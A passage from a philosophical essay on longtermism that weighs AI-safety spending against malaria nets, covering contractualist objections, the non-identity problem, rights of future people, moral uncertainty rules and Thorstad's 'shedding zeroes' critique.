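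In Curran's example, a philanthropist, Arthur, can pay either to save ten patients or for research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of AI killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 people in expectation. If each citizen faced the risk separately, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would die if he treated them instead. But the citizens all face the risk together, so he is almost certain that the research will save nobody.

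On this view, a long-term project can therefore take priority if its beneficiaries face separate risks. Suppose $1 billion would clean up a pollutant that would otherwise kill one in every 100,000 of the 10¹⁴ future people. It would almost certainly save about a billion people, each with a claim as strong as a malaria victim's. The expected benefit is the same as for AI safety, and so is each person's chance of receiving it. Many readers will doubt that the difference between shared and separate risks can matter so much. Curran answers that an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what will actually happen, and so to what we could say to the people we don't help.

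A longtermist could also change the order of the steps, first comparing what each person stands to lose and only then discounting for probability. One death is as serious as another, so all 10¹⁴ claims would count, and AI safety would win. Curran objects that this order would forbid almost any risk. For example, a new flight path might save many passengers time but pass over an island whose one inhabitant would face a minute chance of being killed by a falling plane. If we ignore that probability at first, no amount of saved time can count against her possible death.

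### Wars, elections and volcanoes

Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up small claims would rule out obligations that people do have. A Briton who went to fight in the Second World War made only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects. The same is true of someone who votes, joins an important protest or reduces their carbon footprint. Yet in at least some of these cases the person is required to act, and Greaves and MacAskill think the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

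They concede in a footnote that none of these people is passing up a chance to save many identified lives. This matters a great deal if the alternative to AI safety is treating patients in a hospital, but less if it is nets, because nobody knows which of the 200 million people the nets will save. But a contractualist can also explain some of these duties by appealing to fairness, because someone who stays at home while others fight takes unfair advantage of them. This kind of fairness holds between people who share a burden, so it gives us no similar duty to people in the far future.

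Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a harder case for contractualists. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but contractualism favours Donald, whether we judge by prospects or by outcomes.

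One response is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that guards enough cities against enough disasters can be almost certain of saving people eventually. Curran doubts that this would justify work on catastrophic risks, since it would take an impractical number of projects to make success nearly certain. Greaves and MacAskill's figures support that doubt. If the risk from AI is 0.1%, even removing all of it gives each person only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being saved. Curran acknowledges that judging by programmes also has other problems. A programme with a 70% chance of saving a city would still rank below one certain rescue, and a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a successful programme.

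Curran leaves open which side should give way, and suggests that perhaps no theory can both put someone like Jones first and let us guard against catastrophes. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against these views instead of trying to accommodate them. The volcano example is a good argument for them to use, because few people would leave ten million people unprotected to treat Donald.

### Reasons that never require

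Mogensen thinks the real obstacle is the non-identity problem. In his example, Hiroko faces a choice like the one Clare faces in Parfit's work. If she conceives now, an infection will cause her child to be born blind, but if she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare and grants that waiting would be better, but he denies that she is obliged to wait.

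He asks us to compare Hiroko's options two at a time. She may have a blind child rather than no child, and she may have no child rather than a sighted one. Anyone who says that she may not have the blind child rather than the sighted one needs to explain why. The reason can't be how the choice affects Hiroko, since we can suppose that she would be equally happy whatever she chose. Nor can it be that having the sighted child is better, because that is also better than having no child, and nobody thinks she must have a sighted child rather than none.

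Mogensen's explanation uses the same distinction as Thomas's theories, between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Suppose you could save a stranger at great risk to yourself. That would justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but you wouldn't be required to do it, even if you would otherwise spend the afternoon playing video games. The promise, however, can require you to give up the games. On what Mogensen calls the *Non-Requiring View*, the goodness of a new person's life can justify creating that person but never require it. If so, the size of the future makes no difference to our duties, because multiplying a reason of this kind by 10¹⁴ doesn't turn it into a requirement.

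He also argues that if Hiroko may conceive now on one occasion, she may make the same choice repeatedly, so the total loss grows without limit. This step is weaker. You may turn down any single charity appeal, but it doesn't follow that you may resolve to turn down all future ones. The Non-Requiring View doesn't depend on this step.

A second version of the view adds that lives not worth living do give us reasons that require us to act. In the earlier example, a tyranny would rule over 10¹⁴ people whose welfare would otherwise be 12. If their welfare under it would be 2, we may prevent it for their sake but don't have to. If their welfare would be −2, we have a strong reason to prevent it, which can amount to a duty, as on Thomas's theories.

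Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though nearly all the expected damage will fall on people whose existence depends on the policy we choose. On Mogensen's view, reasons to act can come from the interests of people alive now and from any future lives that climate change would make not worth living. Most later victims probably fall into neither group, so the view seems to leave out much of the reason to act.

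### Rights and justice

Rights offer another basis for climate duties. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people have rights against us now as *expected persons*, people who are sufficiently likely to exist. On this view, we wrong them when we ignore their claims, whoever they turn out to be, even if a later generation repairs the damage in time. Floris compares this to respecting the wishes of the dead, who also don't exist now.

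On this account, future people's rights are less stringent than ours. Expected personhood matters only because being a person matters, and Floris holds that the source of a value is worth more than what derives its value from it. Severe harm to future people still outweighs trivial benefits to us. But if the same money could either prevent climate damage or feed people who are hungry now, and the interests at stake are equally weighty, people alive now take priority. Floris therefore rejects strong longtermism but still counts the far future as a key moral priority.

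The argument for unequal rights is not fully convincing. If expected persons matter because of the people they will become, it seems natural to give their claims full weight and discount only for the chance that they never exist. Burying a bomb that will kill a child in twenty years seems as wrong as burying one that will kill a child tomorrow, if both deaths are equally certain.

Justice to people alive now raises a different problem. According to Long Now Boston's summary of a 2022 talk it hosted, Kieran Setiya said that longtermism overemphasises hypothetical future goods at the expense of current harms and fails to address systemic injustice. This bears on Greaves and MacAskill's second premise, because a government that owes compensation to people it has wronged can't treat that money as free to spend on asteroid detection. Before the stakes-sensitivity argument can apply, someone has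 to work out how much of the budget is already owed, and the number of future lives doesn't help determine that amount.

### Partiality to contemporaries

We may also be entitled to care more about some people than others. Setiya writes in a 2022 *Boston Review* essay that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share" (quoted in City Journal's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*). A special concern for fellow humans would exclude the digital minds counted in the largest estimates, but nobody counted in the restricted estimate. Favouring people alive now would require a closer tie than shared humanity.

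Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers the idea that such a tie lets each generation give extra weight to the generations nearest to it. He calls this *discounting for kinship* and defends it against objections from Parfit. He also finds several apparent limitations, but argues that they mostly do not apply when the decision concerns the whole global community, as with climate change.

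How much this matters depends on how far the weight falls. If generations stay the same size and each counts for half as much as the one before, all later generations together count for only as much as the present one. A billion dollars spent on AI safety is then worth 160,000 lives today, less than the 250,000 for nets. But if the weight never falls below a thousandth, the 10¹⁴ future people count for at least 10¹¹ lives today and the same spending is worth at least a million, so AI safety does better. The weight has to fall below about 1 in 4,000 before nets do better. Most people think they owe something to strangers on other continents with whom they have no ties, which suggests that the weight should level off somewhere. But we can't tell from common sense whether it levels off above or below 1 in 4,000.

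### How much morality can demand

On the restricted estimate, AI safety saves one life in expectation for every dollar. Spending $5 on coffee instead would then mean five fewer lives saved in expectation, or 50 billion fewer on the main estimate. Next to these stakes, almost any prerogative looks minor. Greaves and MacAskill must therefore use "comparatively minor" prerogatives to mean sacrifices that are small in a person's own life, and they need to say how large a sacrifice is too large.

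They say they have nothing to add to the literature on that question. But they argue that even if there is an absolute limit on what morality can demand, rich societies and most people in them are nowhere near it, so we ought to do much more for the far future than we do now. This is plausible, but it falls short of deontic strong longtermism. They measure "near-best" as a share of the greatest benefit available. If someone could give away 80% of her income but gives only the 10% that morality requires, she achieves roughly an eighth of that benefit, which is not near-best.

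Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, points out that philosophers discussing this problem have usually assumed that utilitarianism tells us to give to people in extreme poverty. Utilitarianism seems instead to imply that duties to the long-term future override any duty to help them. The rich would then not be the only people with a complaint, because people in poverty would lose help they might otherwise have received.

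### What a non-consequentialist can still accept

A person who rejects consequentialism can still be a longtermist about her charitable budget. She first decides how much to give, leaving room for her family, her own projects and anything she already owes. She then gives that money wherever it does the most expected good. Switching from bed nets to AI safety requires no further sacrifice from her, so her prerogative to favour her own interests is no longer an objection to it.

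This answers the worry about demandingness but not the objection from small claims. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive now over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. As Heikkinen notes, such views can make the longtermist choice wrong, and then a donor can't decide what to do by asking what would be best. On Mogensen's more permissive view, the donor may give to AI safety for the sake of future people, but she does nothing wrong if she buys malaria nets instead.

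Contractualists can still support long-term projects that are fairly sure to work. Curran suggests leaving money in trust for future people, or perhaps funding research, health and literacy so that progress comes sooner. But bringing progress forward by five years might improve each person's life only slightly, so each person's claim would again be weak. Heikkinen considers limiting longtermism to cases where future people's claims are about as serious as the strongest claims of people alive now. That might shift attention from preventing extinction to preventing futures full of intense suffering. However terrible the suffering would be, though, each person's claim may still be weak when judged by prospects if the chance of success is tiny.

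## Deciding when unsure which ethical view is right

Someone who thinks the total view is probably false may still give it a 10% chance of being right. Preventing extinction matters so much more on the total view than on most rival views that even this 10% chance could determine what she should do.

### Averaging over theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend handling doubts about morality in the same way as doubts about facts. Their default rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If *pᵢ* is a person's credence in theory *i*, and *CWᵢ*(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of option *A* on that theory, she should choose the option with the highest value of

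$$EC(A)=\sum_i p_i\,CW_i(A).$$

Suppose a donor with $1 billion has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a view on which only people alive now count. Saving a life today has the same value on both. With 10¹⁴ future people, Greaves and MacAskill's figures make AI safety worth a billion lives on the total view and 80,000 on the other, while nets are worth 250,000 on either. The expected value of AI safety is then

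$$0.1 \times 10^{9} + 0.9 \times 80{,}000 \approx 10^{8}$$

lives, 400 times that of nets. Nets do better only if her credence in the total view is below about 1 in 6,000.

It can make sense to give a moral theory a 10% chance, even though moral truths could not have been otherwise. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either. Someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π can still sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

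### Which views dominate as populations grow

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, apply this rule to the total view and its main rivals. In the three kinds of case they study, if a person has any nonzero credence in the total view, it eventually determines the ranking as the population grows.

The simplest case is adding one person whose life is good but below average, say with a welfare of 5 when everyone else has 12. On the total view, this is a gain of 5 at any population size. On the average view it is a loss, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Even if one unit of average welfare counts for as much as a billion units of total welfare, someone with 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the average view should favour the addition once the population passes about 13 billion. Splitting credence between the two views therefore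 leads to the total view's verdict in large populations, whereas a variable-value view resembles the total view only in small ones.

In the case of extinction, the objections from rival views need not weaken, but their strength is limited, while the stakes on the total view keep growing with the expected number of future people. In Greaves and Ord's example, the present generation gives up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people per century, the gain is worth 700 million lives and the sacrifice seven million. The net gain on the total view is then 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to support the sacrifice. Their example of space settlement, with 100,000 new planets, gives a ratio of 100 million to one.

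These ratios depend on the same forecasts as before. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. The gain then falls to roughly 280,000 lives, and the sacrifice is a mistake even on the total view.

The result also covers only theories that measure differences in value and rank every pair of outcomes without cycles, which leaves out Bader's and Temkin's views. When someone has credence in several critical-level views, the dominant view is a critical-level view whose level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. The total view counts as a critical-level view with a level of zero. With 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a critical level of 13, the average level is 11.7, so a future of people with welfare 12 is still better than extinction. If the 90% goes to a level of 15 instead, the average is 13.5 and extinction is better.

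### Views that pull the other way

Greaves and Ord doubt that any other serious axiology avoids this result. An axiology could avoid it only by favouring the risk of extinction more and more strongly, without limit, as the possible future population grew. But Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that asymmetric views are also unbounded.

Negative utilitarianism shows how much the result depends on how value is compared across views. Suppose again that each future life contains 15 units of happiness and 3 of suffering. Each life then counts as +12 on the total view and −3 on the negative one. With 10% credence in each view, survival is better if a unit of suffering matters equally on both. If it matters four times as much on the negative view, the two cancel, and if it matters five times as much, extinction is better. A larger population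 multiplies both sides equally, so it doesn't change the result.

### Whether theories share a scale

Neither the average view nor the total view determines how its units of value compare with the other's. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average welfare of 50 to sixteen people with an average of 25. Moving to the larger group lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200, so the larger group looks better if we give the two views equal credence and treat their units as equal. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing anything the view implies, and then the smaller group would look better.

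One solution is to put theories on a common scale by matching them where they agree. The donor's two views differ only about who counts, so it was natural to give a life saved today the same value on both. This is harder when theories agree on less. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant doubt that a theory that strictly bans certain acts can be put on the same scale as one that only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

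Another solution is to cap the stakes by giving each theory the same range between its best and worst options. If the donor's only options are nets and AI safety, each view then has equal stakes, and the 90% prevails. A looser cap might let one theory's stakes be up to a fixed multiple of another's, and she would then fund AI safety if that multiple were above nine. A drawback of equal ranges is that adding a third option can change a theory's range and so reverse the ranking of the first two. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise variance instead of range, and only for theories that have no common scale. Greaves and Ord leave open whether the total view would dominate at realistic population sizes under structural methods of this kind.

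### Fanaticism about theories

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can give great weight to theories that hardly anyone believes. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so maximising expected choiceworthiness forbids the lie. If he also has some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, the calculation has no answer.

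Greaves and Ord reply that infinite values cause the same trouble when we are unsure about facts, so whatever solves that problem should solve this one. This shows that the problem isn't specific to their rule, but it doesn't solve the general problem. For finite stakes, they compare following the total view to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even when a claim is unlikely. They think an honest enquirer should give the total and critical-level views at least 1%, given how unsettled population ethics is. That seems reasonable, and 10% is far above the probabilities that make fanaticism troubling. But they grant that the rule also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, even for someone with a tiny credence in the total view, and that a reader could reasonably reject the rule for this reason.

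### Other ways to decide

If the donor follows the theory she finds most credible, her choice depends on how finely she divides the theories. She buys nets if her 90% counts as confidence in a single person-affecting view. But if it is split among ten slightly different person-affecting views at 9% each, the total view becomes the most credible at 10%, and she funds AI safety although she is 90% sure that nets are better.

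Choosing the option most likely to be right avoids this problem but ignores how much is at stake. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is unsure whether chimpanzees matter morally. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third seems the sensible choice, even though it has no chance of being right.

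A donor can also divide her money among ethical theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the idea that a theory with 10% of your credence should direct 10% of your resources. They think the funder Open Philanthropy works roughly this way. Taken literally, the idea can be wasteful. Someone who splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and the view that creating people is wrong would give half her money to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two donations would cancel out.

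Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine that each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money and can make deals. Both representatives in the example would rather buy malaria nets than achieve nothing, so they agree to buy the nets. When several deals are possible, they work out how much each representative would gain compared with having no deal, multiply those gains together, and choose the deal with the largest product. Multiplying one theory's values by a million doesn't change which deal that is, so the theories don't need a common scale. Similarly, someone torn between preventing extinction and welcoming it could fund work against a lasting tyranny, which would be bad on both views.

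Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, instead imagine a parliament in which each view gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery weighted by votes will choose the winner, which gives the majority a reason to make concessions, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Our donor's parliament has 10 delegates for the total view and 90 for the other. If both sides think the first few million dollars do the most good, they may prefer a guaranteed split to a gamble on the whole sum. If they reach no deal, nets win by 90 to 10.

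| Rule | What the donor does with $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, matched on present lives | All to AI safety |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges | All to nets |
| Most credible theory | All to nets |
| Option most likely to be right | All to nets |
| Bargaining from proportional shares | $100 million to AI safety, $900 million to nets |
| Parliament | All to nets, or a compromise |

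In a moral parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that every decision has very high stakes, which limits fanaticism. However, the parliament's decisions can form a cycle. If three equally credible theories rank three options in rotating order, two-thirds of the delegates prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, but think almost any way of avoiding fanaticism will have it.

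The donor's choice therefore depends on the rule she uses as much as on her credence. If she splits the money in proportion to her credence in each view, she gives AI safety 10% whether she expects 10¹⁴ future people or 10²⁴. The large numbers count in full only if she puts the views' stakes on a shared scale and averages them, weighted by her credence.

### Removing orders of magnitude

Even on that rule, her 10% credence cuts the expected value of longtermist action by a factor of ten. Thorstad's strategy, which he calls "shedding zeroes" on Reflective Altruism, is to combine such reductions. Longtermists often answer a single doubt by saying they need only a modest credence in the disputed claim. Thorstad accepts that this may work once, but each use divides the expected value again, and even the most optimistic estimates can withstand only a limited number of these reductions.

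A ledger shows how the strategy works. It starts from the ratio of AI safety's benefit to that of bed nets under each of Greaves and MacAskill's three population estimates, and it counts only the benefit to future people. All four factors are illustrative.

| Doubt | Divide by | 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ratio | | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁷ | 4,000 |
| Later risk: 1% credence that the danger passes | 100 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 400,000 | 40 |
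| Tractability: $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk, not 1% | 100 | 4 × 10⁹ | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Population growth: 10% credence that numbers stay high | 10 | 4 × 10⁸ | 400 | 0.04 |
| Moral theory: 10% credence in the total view | 10 | 4 × 10⁷ | 40 | 0.004 |

AI safety still beats nets on the two larger estimates, but not on the restricted one. If each of the four factors were a thousand, AI safety would beat nets by a factor of 40 on the main estimate and lose on the other two. For the two options to come out equal, the four factors would have to average about 2,500 on the main estimate, 80 on the low estimate and 8 on the restricted one.

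A ratio above one may also be too low to support what longtermists want to claim. The stakes-sensitivity argument requires the longtermist option to be much better than the alternatives, so Thorstad argues that the case for a duty weakens as the stakes shrink. Small probabilities also become smaller when multiplied. A $10,000 gift to AI safety has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. If its value also depends on a claim with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true and a moral theory with a 10% chance of being right, the combined chance is 10⁻¹⁵, barely above the threshold below which Monton would ignore it.

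### Counting a doubt twice

The ledger is unfair to longtermists in one respect, because it counts two doubts twice. Greaves and MacAskill's main and low estimates rest on small credences that humanity will settle the Solar System, and those credences already allow for the chance that humanity dies out early or that its population shrinks. A critic who thinks the credences are too high should lower them instead of keeping them and dividing by a thousand for the same two doubts.

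The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives can be read in two ways. If it means a million years at ten billion lives per century, with no allowance for failure, both deductions are fair. If it means a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, it already includes both deductions, and making them again would count them twice. Only tractability and moral theory then remain to be deducted, so the final ratio is 4 instead of 0.004, which reverses the result.

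Doubts can also partly overlap, as those about birth rates and later extinction risks do. If the danger passes because people learn to control superintelligence, vast numbers of digital minds become more likely, and the deduction for population should be smaller. Each factor must therefore be estimated on the assumption that the claims in the rows above it are true. Thorstad describes his challenges as an overlapping network.

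Some moral objections can't be represented as a discount on expected value. A contractualist who refuses to add up small claims rejects the sum used to value AI safety, rather than dividing the result by ten, so a larger future would not change her mind.

### How many zeros a doubt can remove

Longtermists can reply that a doubt expressed as a credence usually removes few zeros. A credence of 10% removes one and 1% removes two, while the main estimate has more than thirteen to lose. In a podcast interview quoted in the forum thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Thorstad imagines longtermists conceding eight orders of magnitude over population and nine over the time of perils. Those concessions would defeat the main estimate, but they require credences of one in 100 million and one in a billion, and doubts about the evidence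 for a claim do not by themselves justify such confidence that it is false. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the thread that very large populations are not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it.

Another commenter, trammell, argued that longtermists need only one good option, and that anyone with a dollar to give can give it to asteroid monitoring. This project avoids most of the doubt about tractability. On the main estimate, it starts at about 11 million times the value of nets and is still worth 1,100 times as much after the other three deductions. On the low estimate, it starts at 11 times the value of nets and ends up worth far less than them. Karthik Tadepalli objected that most longtermists put their money into AI, so a defence that relies on asteroids doesn't support what they do.

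The factors have very uneven support. Thorstad's models and current birth rates give some support to the deductions for later risk and population, but the credences of 1% and 10% are assumptions. Greaves and Ord can give some support to the deduction for moral theory by pointing to the many philosophers who accept the total view, but this supports a credence of at least 1% better than it supports 10% in particular.

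Estimates of tractability still have the least support on either side, and tractability will change as spending grows. Greaves and Tarsney note that the standard argument estimates cost-effectiveness only near the current level of spending. Even someone with no doubts about the total view could consistently accept that argument and think bed nets would be the better buy once the world was spending 2% of its income on these risks.
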